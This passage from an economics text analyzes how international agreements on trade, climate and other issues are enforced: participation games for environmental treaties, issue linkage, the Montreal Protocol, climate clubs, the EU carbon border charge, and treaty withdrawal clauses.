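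The American tariffs fit the model's account of motives less well. Bagwell and Staiger expect protection to follow surges in particular imports, and they give no reason to base a tariff on a country's overall trade surplus. Studies of the 2018 American tariffs, including one by Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and Weinstein, found that foreign sellers hardly lowered their prices, so American buyers paid nearly the whole tax. If that holds generally, the gain of 300 in the example does not exist, and the government must want something else, such as revenue, the support of protected industries or bargaining power. The self-enforcement condition still applies if the payoffs are political, but an observer who infers those payoffs from governments' actions can make the condition fit almost any outcome.

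The responses are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which one breach ends cooperation for everyone. Most countries kept their tariffs on one another low, which suggests that the agreement among the remaining members does not depend on American participation, at least for now. When Canada retaliated, the United States treated the retaliation as a new offence. Farrell and Maskin's penance works only if the offender accepts it, and a larger country may prefer to escalate.

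Canada's government now gives a more modest reason for its tariffs: to protect its producers in their home market. According to Mondaq's account of the dispute, retaliation alone is unlikely to move the United States, although it has real economic and political effects. Canada has meanwhile looked for other customers. In November it substantially concluded free-trade talks with the ASEAN group of Southeast Asian countries and extended a tariff-relief arrangement with China to the end of 2028, according to The Rio Times' *USA & Canada Intelligence Brief* (2026). This reduces what Canada would lose in another dispute with the United States. But if trade between the two countries shrinks permanently, each will have less to lose by breaking their next agreement.

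Charette bases her case for an interim deal on American prices rather than Canadian retaliation. She argues that the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, showed how much voters care about affordability, and that a deal would lower their costs. If the president agrees, the cost of his tariffs to American buyers may have restrained him more than Canada's retaliation did.

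## How many countries will join and stay in an environmental agreement

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributed. A country that stays out of a climate treaty therefore keeps most of the treaty's benefits without breaking any promise. Trade and lending are different, because Canada can raise tariffs on American goods without raising them on Japanese goods, and a bank can lend to one government and refuse another. So a climate treaty has to give countries a reason to join, as well as a reason to comply once they have joined.

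### Why only three countries sign

Economists usually study membership in an environmental agreement as a two-stage game. Each country first chooses whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts (abatement) that maximize their combined gains, while each outsider considers only its own. A coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

Suppose N identical countries each gain b from every unit of abatement anywhere in the world. A country that abates q pays cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country outside the agreement abates until the next unit would cost more than the b it gains, which happens at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k countries count the gains to all k, so each abates k times as much, or kb/c.

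Now suppose one of the k members leaves. With abatement in units of b/c and money in units of b²/c, it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Its own abatement falls by k − 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining members also abates one unit less, because they no longer count its gains. World abatement therefore falls by 2(k − 1), and the country stays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2, which simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

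This is true only for k between 1 and 3. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the membership, while the loss grows only in proportion to it. The table shows the outcome for 100 countries.

| Members | World abatement | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 99.5 |
| 3 | 106 | 101.5 | 105.5 |
| 4 | 112 | 104 | 111.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | – |

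A member of the coalition of four would leave because it would get 105.5 outside. A country that left the coalition of 100 would nearly double its net gain, to 9,801.5. Three members are just willing to stay, and they achieve about 0.1 percent of what full cooperation would add to the world's net gains. If the world had only ten countries, three members would achieve about 12 percent, according to figures in a study published by FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. According to the study, it is unclear how the coalition would form, since every country would rather stay outside. It is easier to see how one would form when countries differ, because some gain more from joining than others.

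Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that b and c cancel out of the condition. Worse climate damage makes a treaty more valuable and free riding more tempting in the same proportion, so the limit remains three countries.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, prove that the limit of three depends on the shape of the costs. If benefits are linear, the limit holds whenever the cost of each further unit rises at a constant or increasing rate. Otherwise a stable coalition can be of any size. In one of their examples, each country can abate at most one unit, and each unit abated brings every country a gain of 1. If a unit costs 19.5, a coalition gains from abating only if it has at least 20 members. If one of the 20 left, the other 19 would stop abating, so each stays for a net gain of 0.5. If a new technology cuts the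 cost to 4.5, five members are enough, and the stable coalition shrinks to five. With 100 countries, the cheaper technology reduces the world's net gain from 1,610 to about 478.

Other innovations have the opposite effect. If countries can replace much of their coal power at nearly the same price per unit, one more member may lead the whole coalition to abate much more, so that member would lose a lot by leaving. Karp and Simon conclude that economists have been too pessimistic about treaties without penalties. A negotiator would still need to know the cost curves to tell which effect an innovation will have.

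### Large coalitions that achieve little

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also analyzed a coalition that moves first. In his model, the benefit of each further unit of abatement shrinks as the world abates more, so outsiders abate less when the coalition abates more, and the coalition allows for this when it sets its own abatement. In his simulations, the stable coalition could have anywhere from two members to all the countries. But when many countries share the problem, most of them sign only if full cooperation would improve little on what they would do without an agreement.

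In 2006, Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph, and separately Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis, narrowed this result by showing that Barrett's large coalitions require members to cut their emissions to zero or below. A country cannot cut its emissions below zero unless it removes gases from the air. In *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013), Eichner and Pethig report that a stable coalition has no more than four members if all countries still emit something. They add a world market for fuel and find that trade can make the stable coalition considerably larger. In their numerical examples, however, world emissions are only slightly lower than without a treaty, regardless of the number of members.

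### Punishment by a crowd

In these models, countries decide once whether to join, and the only penalty for leaving is that the others abate a little less. Countries that meet every year can threaten a harsher penalty. FAO calculates that if a single breach ended all cooperation for good, full cooperation in the basic model would hold whenever the discount factor, δ, is at least 1/2, however many countries take part. This is the same threshold as in the two-state prisoner's dilemma.

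Some treaties contain a threat of this kind. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes an agreement on a shared resource that lets any party end the whole treaty after a violation if the parties cannot agree on a remedy. But permanent breakdown would cut each of the 100 countries' annual payoffs from 5,000 to 99.5, so they would all rather cancel the punishment. Barrett's second model therefore allows only renegotiation-proof punishments, which the countries would not all prefer to cancel.

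A simpler example shows why this is hard in a large group. Suppose abating costs a country 10 a year and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If n members abate, each has a net gain of n − 10. Under the penance that Farrell and Maskin proposed, a country that breaches the treaty abates alone for a year, so each of the punishers gets 1. With 11 members, cooperation is also worth 1 to each, so the punishers have no reason to call off the punishment. With 50 members, cooperation is worth 40 to each, so each punisher would give up 39 to punish one offender. With 200 members, this penance could work only if abating cost at least 199, and full cooperation would then leave each member at most 1 better off.

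The treaty could instead name a few members to punish an offender. With 100 members and δ of at least 0.9, it is enough for ten to stop abating for a year while the offender resumes. The ten each get 90, the same as under cooperation. But the other 89 each lose 10 and could afford to pay the ten not to punish.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, reaches a similar conclusion in general form. For some problems even three countries are too many for full cooperation, while for others 200 can cooperate fully, but only when cooperation gains little. FAO gives an example with 100 countries. At one cost of abatement, they would abate 1 unit in total if they acted separately and 99 if they cooperated, but no more than 67 countries could sustain full cooperation. When abatement is about a third cheaper, they would abate 35 units separately and still 99 together. All 100 can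 then cooperate, but the gain from cooperation is less than half as large as in the first case.

Barrett concludes that the main limit on cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of enforcing compliance. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to enforce than participation, because other countries take time to detect cheating but see at once when a country stays out. In the basic model with 100 countries, this lag raises a cheating country's gain for the year only from 9,801.5 to 9,900.5. The lag matters more if it lasts for years or if the other countries had planned a heavy punishment.

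### Thresholds and payments

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. If the basic model's treaty required all 100, a country that refused would get 99.5 instead of 5,000, so every country would sign. This assumes that the others would abandon the treaty over one refusal. If 99 had signed, each could still get 4,901.5 by going ahead, so they would probably waive the rule. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions, and it met both conditions without the United States. A threshold also doesn't stop a country from leaving once the treaty is in force.

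Members could also pay outsiders to join. When a fourth country joins the coalition of three, its net gain falls from 105.5 to 104, while each of the original members gains 2.5. If each original member paid the newcomer 0.5, the payments would cover its loss and leave each of them 2 better off. But each would then have 103.5 and could get 105.5 by leaving. The payment works only if the first three have already bound themselves to stay, which the treaty was supposed to achieve.

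Payments between dissimilar countries have a similar weakness. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, rich countries agreed to cover the extra costs of conservation in poor ones. Every rich country benefits from the species saved, so each would like the others to pay. In one case in FAO's simulations, full cooperation would add 1,823 to the joint net gain of 20 donors, but at most three donors can sustain it. In another case, as many as 71 donors could sustain full cooperation, but it would add only 0.02.

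### Treaties that set their own length

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* presents a model, developed with Marco Battaglini, in which a flaw in treaties helps them attract more members. Countries can agree on emission limits but not on how much each invests in green technology. A country with a lot of solar and wind power can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it in the next round of talks. Expecting this, countries invest little when a treaty is about to expire. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is a drawback of short treaties.

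The members also negotiate how long the treaty will last. If all the expected countries join, they choose a permanent treaty. If one country stays out, they may sign for a single period and wait for it to join. During that period they invest no more than they would without a treaty. The free rider therefore loses more than it would in the basic model, so a larger coalition can be stable.

The maximum size of the coalition depends on the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy. With a δ of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow up to 39 members when this ratio is 0.95. If green technology is twice as expensive as using less energy, countries rely on it less, so the threat of low investment is weaker and the limit falls to four. At a ratio of 0.2, low investment would be so harmful that a coalition of more than 24 would sign a permanent treaty without one missing member rather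 than wait for it, which removes the threat of low investment.

The limit returns to three if the treaty's length is fixed in advance or if members can also agree on investment. Coalitions of two or three remain stable in every version, so a large coalition forms only if countries expect it to. The model also assumes that members keep to their emission limits while the treaty lasts. It explains why a country would join, but relies on external enforcement, or something equivalent, for compliance.

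### Asking for less

A treaty can attract more members by requiring less of each. Suppose the k members of the basic treaty count one another's gains at only a fraction λ of their full value. Each then abates 1 + λ(k − 1) times as much as an outsider, and by the same reasoning as before, the treaty can have at most 1 + 2/λ members.

| Weight on other members' gains (λ) | Members, out of 100 countries | World abatement |
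|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 106 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 142 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 298 |

A treaty that requires little of everyone achieves far more here than one that requires a lot of three countries, although 298 is still only 3 percent of full cooperation. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation*, study such weights in a model where countries can join or leave at any time. Looser agreements attract more members. They end sooner when the time horizon is finite, but still leave countries better off than tight ones. Colombo and colleagues treat Kyoto as an agreement with a weight near one and the 2015 Paris Agreement as one with a much lower weight. The treaty's designers choose the weight, and members are assumed to respect it.

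Countries may also join for domestic reasons. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider governments that expect to lose office. Each would like its successors to protect the environment but prefers to spend its own money on other things, and a treaty lets it bind them. Let p, between 0 and 1, be the extra weight that a government puts on all later years, so that p = 1 means no bias towards the present. Let s be the harm that a country's pollution does to each other country, as a share of the harm it does at home. The largest stable coalition then has

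2 + √(1 + (1 − p²)/s²)

members, rounded down. With a p of 0.8 and an s of 0.1, which might describe a mostly local problem, that is eight. Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they come from, so s is 1, and the formula never gives more than three.

A convention that requires the same of each member, however many join, does better. With a p of 0.8, every government would sign one that required up to 50 percent more abatement than it would otherwise do, because the duty starts later and falls on its successors. In the basic model nobody would sign, because existing members do nothing extra when a new one joins. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands fits this account. A country joins by protecting at least one wetland, and membership has grown from 23 countries in 1975 to 172. Harstad and Kessler's explanation holds only if governments cannot bind their successors by ordinary law and those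 successors cannot easily leave the treaty.

### Kyoto, Paris and the evidence

Real environmental agreements are much larger than the basic model predicts. According to Harstad, they have 25 members on average, and more than three quarters have over five. The model does better in laboratory experiments. Karp and Simon cite three from 2009 that found moderate support for low participation in the simplest version of the game. In one of them, by Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl, players saw who had joined their organization and then voted on whether to put it into effect. They mostly did so only when everyone had joined. The basic model assumes that members will go ahead without a free rider whenever they would benefit, but many players refused to. It is uncertain whether governments would refuse as readily as a few students playing for small sums.

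Harstad counts only two observations of climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris. Under Kyoto, 37 countries accepted emissions limits, with an average cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels in the first period. Developing countries had no binding limits, the United States never ratified, and Eastern European members had very lax targets. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each government choose its own target. Each government must submit a new pledge every five years but is not legally obliged to fulfill it. The model of partial cooperation predicts this trade-off between how many countries join and how much each must do.

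Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges under the Paris Agreement. In September, China, the largest emitter, announced that it would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. In November, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under their existing policies. The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C. Governments have thus promised more than they are doing, but less than their common goal requires. The theory of shallow treaties does not explain well why the United States has since left the agreement, because it could have stayed and chosen a weak target.

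Wide membership does not show how much a treaty achieves. Nearly every country signed the biodiversity convention, which FAO noted could mean either that countries had agreed to cooperate fully or that they had written down what they would have done anyway. Investors apparently expected the Paris Agreement to have some effect. Colombo and colleagues report that shares in the coal company Peabody Energy fell 11.3 percent after the agreement, while a fund of clean energy companies rose 1.4 percent. But share prices reflect expected profits, not emissions, and solar power has since become so cheap that many countries would be installing it without a treaty.

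## Tying separate agreements together

Issue linkage makes cooperation on one matter depend on conduct in another. For example, the members of a climate treaty could deter free riders by restricting trade with them. Two relationships can be linked without a treaty, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, where workers quit because their government cheated its bankers. Governments can also write the link into an agreement, as they did when they brought patents and copyrights under the WTO's system of retaliation.

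### Pooling spare enforcement

Suppose two states have agreements on two issues. On issue A, a state that cheats gains 1 at once and loses 3 later. On issue B, it gains 3 and loses 2. If the agreements are separate, A holds with 2 to spare and B fails. Now suppose a breach of either agreement ends both. A state that cheats on one will lose both, so it might as well cheat on both. But cheating on both would gain it 4 and lose it 5, so it keeps both agreements.

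*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) developed this idea for firms that compete in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates it with two markets. Firms can keep prices high in the first if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In the second, where the future counts for less, they need a δ of about 0.71. If price-cutting in either market starts a price war in both, a δ of 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both.

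Linking agreements helps only if one of them has more enforcement than it needs. Linking two copies of issue B would achieve nothing, since a party that cheated on both would gain 6 and lose 4. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket Contact*, notes that pooling makes no difference when the firms and markets are identical.

Linking can also break an agreement that would hold on its own. If a state that cheats on A later loses only 1.5, A still holds alone, but a state that cheats on both agreements now gains 4 and loses 3.5. Both agreements then fail, and the states would have done better to keep them separate.

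Breakdowns can spread even if nobody cheats. Thomas considers firms that cannot tell whether poor sales come from a rival's price cut or weak demand, the problem that Green and Porter analyzed. These firms respond to poor sales with a permanent price war. Suppose each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of poor sales.

| | Both markets cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
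| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Thomas calls these strategies too simple, because firms could reserve the harshest punishment for poor results in both markets at once. But if one market is perfectly transparent and nobody cheats there, it never has poor results, so firms never use the harshest punishment and it deters nothing. An agreement that is easy to monitor may therefore do little to support one that is hard to monitor.

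### Moving cooperation or creating it

In the first example, A had enforcement to spare because the states had nothing more to agree on there. If instead they had already cut tariffs as far as they could enforce, they would have to give up some cooperation on trade to get more on another issue. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, calls this the reallocation of enforcement and distinguishes it from linkage that makes more cooperation possible on both issues.

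Reallocation can still be worthwhile. For the two large trading countries with a δ of 0.7, a tariff war would cost each 467 in present value and cheating on free trade would gain 300, which leaves 167 to spare. An environmental agreement that falls short by 200 would therefore fail even if they linked it to free trade. If they instead agreed on a tariff of 2, cheating would gain only 243 and a tariff war would cost 462, which leaves 219 to spare, enough for the environmental agreement. The tariff would cost each country only 2 a year, but consumers of imports would pay more, and they may not be the people who benefit from a cleaner environment.

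Whether linkage can create cooperation depends on how the payoffs from the two issues interact. Suppose cheating on either issue gains a government 3 now but loses it 2.5 later, so neither agreement holds alone. If the government could manage without one agreement but would suffer badly without both, losing both might lower its later payoff by 7 instead of 5. Cheating on both gains at most 6, so the linked agreements hold. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls such issues substitutes.

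If the issues are complements, a state gains more from cheating on both together than the total it would gain from cheating on each alone. Keeping the agreements separate does not remove this temptation, because the state can still breach both at once. Spagnolo suggests handing each issue to an independent agency, such as a central bank, that would not coordinate its breaches with the rest of the government. If linking the agreements would prevent this delegation, separate agreements may work better.

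Limão asks when trade and environmental policies interact in a way that supports cooperation. A tariff raises domestic production of the protected good. If production pollutes, and the damage grows faster than output, the higher output makes a pollution tax more valuable. A government would therefore hurt itself by raising its tariff and cutting its pollution tax at the same time, which makes breaching both agreements less attractive. In Limão's model, linkage creates cooperation only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and lobbies for protection are not too powerful. Tariffs on cars and rules on whaling do not interact in this way, so linking them can only move enforcement from one to the other.

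### When a rule against separate deals backfires

Limão and Spagnolo let governments use linked threats but also let them cooperate on one issue alone. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, study a stricter rule, under which countries must cooperate on both issues or on neither. Their model has three identical countries that trade with one another and pollute one another. It assumes that any agreement they sign is binding, so it concerns which agreements form rather than how countries enforce them.

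In one example with three countries, imports make up 63 percent of the demand for traded goods, and each country gets a payoff of 0.722 from full cooperation. Without the rule tying the agreements together, one country can leave the environmental agreement, keep free trade, and get 0.742, because the other two have no better option than to continue without it. With the rule, the country that leaves also faces a trade bloc formed by the other two and gets only 0.642, so it stays.

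In another example, imports make up only 10 percent and the payoff from full cooperation is 0.907. Under the rule, a country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, because it gains more from free riding than it loses in trade. The other two get 0.866 if they keep both agreements. They would prefer to stop cutting pollution and keep only their trade bloc, which would give them 0.868 and the country that left 0.859. That prospect would have kept the third country in, but the rule forbids the other two from cooperating on trade alone. Ending both agreements would give them only 0.863, so they keep both and let the third country free ride.

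Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of two parameters. The tie-in rule affected whether full cooperation was stable in 37 percent of them. In nine tenths of those cases it made an unstable agreement stable, and in the rest it made a stable agreement unstable. They expect tie-in rules to help with environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and to be more likely to hinder cooperation on climate change. The margins are small, though, and with a different bargaining rule the tie-in has no effect in either example.

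### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known environmental treaty to have used linkage successfully. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later also banned exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that met the treaty's standards without joining could escape the bans. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

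The penalty for staying out grows with membership. Suppose a country saves 30 by staying out and loses 1 for every member that stops trading with it. It stays out if there are 20 members and joins if there are 40. So either nobody or everybody might join, depending on how many others each country expects to join. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its first members were already a large market.

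The protocol also gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the rich members set up a fund to pay these countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such payments. South Korea, which had a growing industry to protect, also joined in 1992, and observers often attribute its decision to the trade ban. But the money, the threat of the ban and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

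The United States had little need of either inducement. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, it would have acted without a treaty. The large gap between benefits and costs helps explain why rich countries acted early and were willing to pay others to join. The fund and the trade ban probably mattered more to poor countries, which had more urgent uses for their money.

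### A climate club

Cutting greenhouse gases is expensive relative to what any single country gains from its own cuts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a tariff on all imports from countries without one. He divides the world into 15 regions and tests carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brings in nearly every region, but at $100 many stay out even with a 10 percent tariff.

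In the basic participation model, a more ambitious agreement needs a much larger trade penalty to enforce it. With 100 countries, a country that leaves full cooperation gains 4,801.5, so the penalty must be at least that large. If members count one another's gains at only a tenth of their value, a country that leaves gains about 39. Each member then gets about 1,031, compared with 5,000 under full cooperation. The weaker agreement therefore provides about a fifth of the benefit of full cooperation with less than a hundredth of the penalty.

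Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants trade law changed to forbid retaliation. That is a strong assumption for a club that might have to penalize the United States or China, since Canada and the United States have each retaliated against the other's tariffs. The club's members are also supposed to gain from the tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices. If the members' own buyers pay most of the tax, as Americans did in 2018, the penalty costs the club more and hurts outsiders less. The first few members would also bear the cost of tariffs before the club was large enough to attract anyone else.

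### Europe's border carbon charge

The European Union has adopted something narrower. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers of certain goods for the emissions from making them, at the same price European producers pay. The full system began on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, hydrogen, fertilizers and electricity (S&P Global, 2026). The first price was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and importers start buying certificates in February 2027, according to Stone (2026) in *EU carbon border levy certificate price confirmed for first quarter of 2026*. They have until 30 September 2027 to hand in certificates for 2026. An importer who fails to do so owes a penalty of €100 per tonne. The importer still has to hand in the certificates, according to CM Trade Law's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price* (2026).

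Importers have thus been accruing charges in 2026 that they have not yet paid, and the charges are small. European producers still receive most of their emission permits free, and the EU reduces the border charge to match. Suppose a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the EU's benchmark is also 2 tonnes. The full charge would be about €151, but only 2.5 percent of it, or less than €4, applies in 2026. The share rises each year until the free permits end in 2034. The price also depends on European politics. Permit prices fell from above €90 in January to the low €60s by mid-March because of uncertainty about reform of the carbon market, according to Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price* (2026).

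The EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If a foreign government charged €30 a tonne, its own treasury would collect that €30 and the importer would owe the EU only the rest. This gives governments a reason to tax emissions themselves. Turkey has since passed a law for a carbon market, and China has extended its own to steel, cement and aluminum, but both had earlier plans to do so.

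The charge is a weak penalty for free riding because it applies only to goods that a country sells to Europe. A steelmaker can send its cleanest output there and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods because most of a country's emissions don't come from making exports. Powerful countries outside the EU can also bargain over the rules. In August 2025, as part of their tariff deal, the EU promised the United States that it would work on "additional flexibilities" in the charge.

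### Labor and forests in trade agreements

Many trade agreements contain labor or environmental terms, and evidence suggests that some of them work. Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta compared trade agreements with and without provisions to protect forests. Deforestation rose after agreements that lacked these provisions, and the provisions offset that increase where they were included. Countries that accept such terms may already intend to protect their forests, which could explain part of the difference.

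The details of enforcement matter. American unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was not enforcing its labor laws. Nine years later, arbitrators ruled that it had failed to enforce some of them, but that the United States had not shown the effect on trade that the agreement required. The North American agreement of 2020, by contrast, allows penalties against a single factory. In its first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, held a new vote under outside observation, rejected their old union's contract, and later chose an independent union. Mexico had already promised such votes in its own labor reform, but the threat to the factory's exports made it costly to ignore a flawed vote.

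Rewards can work too. From 1999 the United States let Cambodia export more clothing if working conditions improved, and inspectors from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, checked the factories. Conditions improved, but the arrangement lost its main reward when worldwide textile quotas ended in 2005.

### Threats that cost the punisher

To carry out a linked threat, the injured state must give up an agreement that is working. In the first example, a state whose partner cheats on B is supposed to end A as well, although A benefits both. A partner that cheats only on B and expects to keep A gains 3 and loses 2. If it thinks there is a chance p of losing A too, its expected loss is 2 + 3p, so the threat deters it only if p is at least one third.

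Limão admits that governments might not carry out a joint punishment once it was due. He expects that applying a test like Farrell and Maskin's would reduce cooperation both with and without linkage, so the comparison between the two would stay much the same. His expectation is doubtful where linkage works by threatening the more valuable agreement, because the injured state then has more to lose by carrying out the threat.

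The European Union's record suggests that governments do hesitate. The EU can withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries that seriously violate labor or human rights, but between 1997 and 2020 it did so only four times, against Myanmar, Belarus, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. It withdrew preferences for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, and the Cambodian government later excluded the main opposition party from the 2023 election.

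Some penalties benefit those who impose them. The ozone treaty's import ban protected members' manufacturers from cheaper competition, and Europe's border charge raises revenue and shields its steelmakers. Such threats are easier to believe, but outsiders have less reason to trust that compliance will end the penalty. Limão quotes the economist Kym Anderson's warning that producers and some environmental groups both gain by demanding import restrictions together. Russia challenged the border charge at the WTO in 2025, and India has called it protectionism. A government that believes the charge is protectionist will expect the EU to find another reason to keep it, so it has little to gain by cutting emissions to avoid the charge.

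## Withdrawal clauses and what leaving costs

A government that regrets a treaty can violate it or withdraw from it. Models of repeated games usually treat both as defection, but the law distinguishes them. Helfer points out in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a state commits no breach if it follows the treaty's exit rules. It gives up its vote and can lose the treaty's benefits, but the other parties gain no legal right to suspend their own obligations in response. The state remains responsible for any violations it committed before it left.

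### When the law lets a state leave

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty does not mention leaving, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

This wording is a compromise. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that one drafter proposed a list that would let states leave alliances and trade treaties but not peace, boundary or disarmament treaties. The other drafters disagreed about the list, and lawyers still argue about individual treaties. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the treaty's oversight committee replied that no party can leave, because the rights belong to a country's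 people. But a determined state may leave anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause. It returned the next year, paid part of its missed dues and accepted that it had merely been absent.

Article 60 sets out how parties may respond to a material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured party may end or suspend it. If it has more, the others must agree unanimously to expel the offender or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty.

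Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. This test is very hard to meet. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on Danube dams, although communism had collapsed in both countries and the project had become less profitable. A state that wants to leave a treaty therefore usually relies on a withdrawal clause.

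### How the clauses differ

Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Nearly all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods are twelve and six months, and most clauses do not require the withdrawing party to give a reason.

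| Treaty | Earliest notice | Notice period | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | At any time | None | No reasons needed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | At any time | 3 months | The state must name the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests |
| Landmine ban | At any time | 6 months | The state must explain its reasons, and cannot complete its exit while at war |
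| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | After 3 years | 1 year | No reasons needed |
| Energy Charter Treaty | After 5 years | 1 year | Existing investments stay protected for another 20 years |

In most arms control treaties, including those between the United States and Russia, the departing state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. It has to give the other parties a reason, but they cannot overrule its decision.

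Koremenos, cited in Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), found that notice periods tend to be longer where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Koremenos also found that waiting periods, the years that must pass before a party may give notice, tend to be longer where a government may later want to abandon its own promise.

### What notice takes away

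The two-state game from the basic condition shows why notice helps against cheating. A state gets 3 a year for cooperation, 1 after a breakdown, and 5 for cheating alone. The table gives the present value of each choice for a patient state (discount factor δ = 0.9) and an impatient one.

| Choice | Yearly payoffs | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 forever | 30 | 5 |
| Give a year's notice and comply until then | 3, then 1 | 12 | 3.7 |
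| Leave or cheat without warning | 5, then 1 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Cheat secretly for three years | 5, 5, 5, then 1 | 20.8 | 7.9 |

The impatient state would leave immediately if the treaty required no notice, but would stay if it had to give a year's notice. A state that gives notice never gets a payoff of 5 in any year, so giving notice appeals only to a state that no longer finds cooperation worthwhile.

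A notice requirement does not stop the impatient state from cheating in secret. These payoffs also give a departing state no reason to comply during the notice period, because it has no later cooperation to protect. Lending with a known last date fails for the same reason. The other states can foresee this and stop cooperating as soon as they receive notice, in which case the departing state gets 1 immediately. A state that complies to the end must have some other motive, such as its other dealings with the same partners.

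A right to leave can also make a state more willing to join. Suppose a treaty has a three-in-four chance of bringing a state a gain of 3 a year and a one-in-four chance of bringing it a loss of 7 a year, and the state learns which only after joining. If it could never leave and would always keep its word, the treaty would be worth 0.5 a year on average, less than the 1 it gets without a treaty, so it would not join. If it can leave on a year's notice, it would bear the loss of 7 only once. With a δ of 0.9, joining is then worth 23 in present value, compared with 10 for staying out. The state would join even if the notice period were 13 years.

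But the right to withdraw also makes a state's promise less valuable to its partner. Suppose the partner has to spend 4 to adapt to the treaty and then gains 2 a year while the treaty lasts. Two guaranteed years have a present value of only 3.8, but three are worth 5.4, so the partner needs a three-year guarantee, which a waiting period before withdrawal can provide. Helfer describes both effects and warns that if leaving is too easy, states will do so whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to sign, or violate the treaty when it becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

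### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had any exits. Even so, from 1975 onward a state left a treaty every ten days on average.

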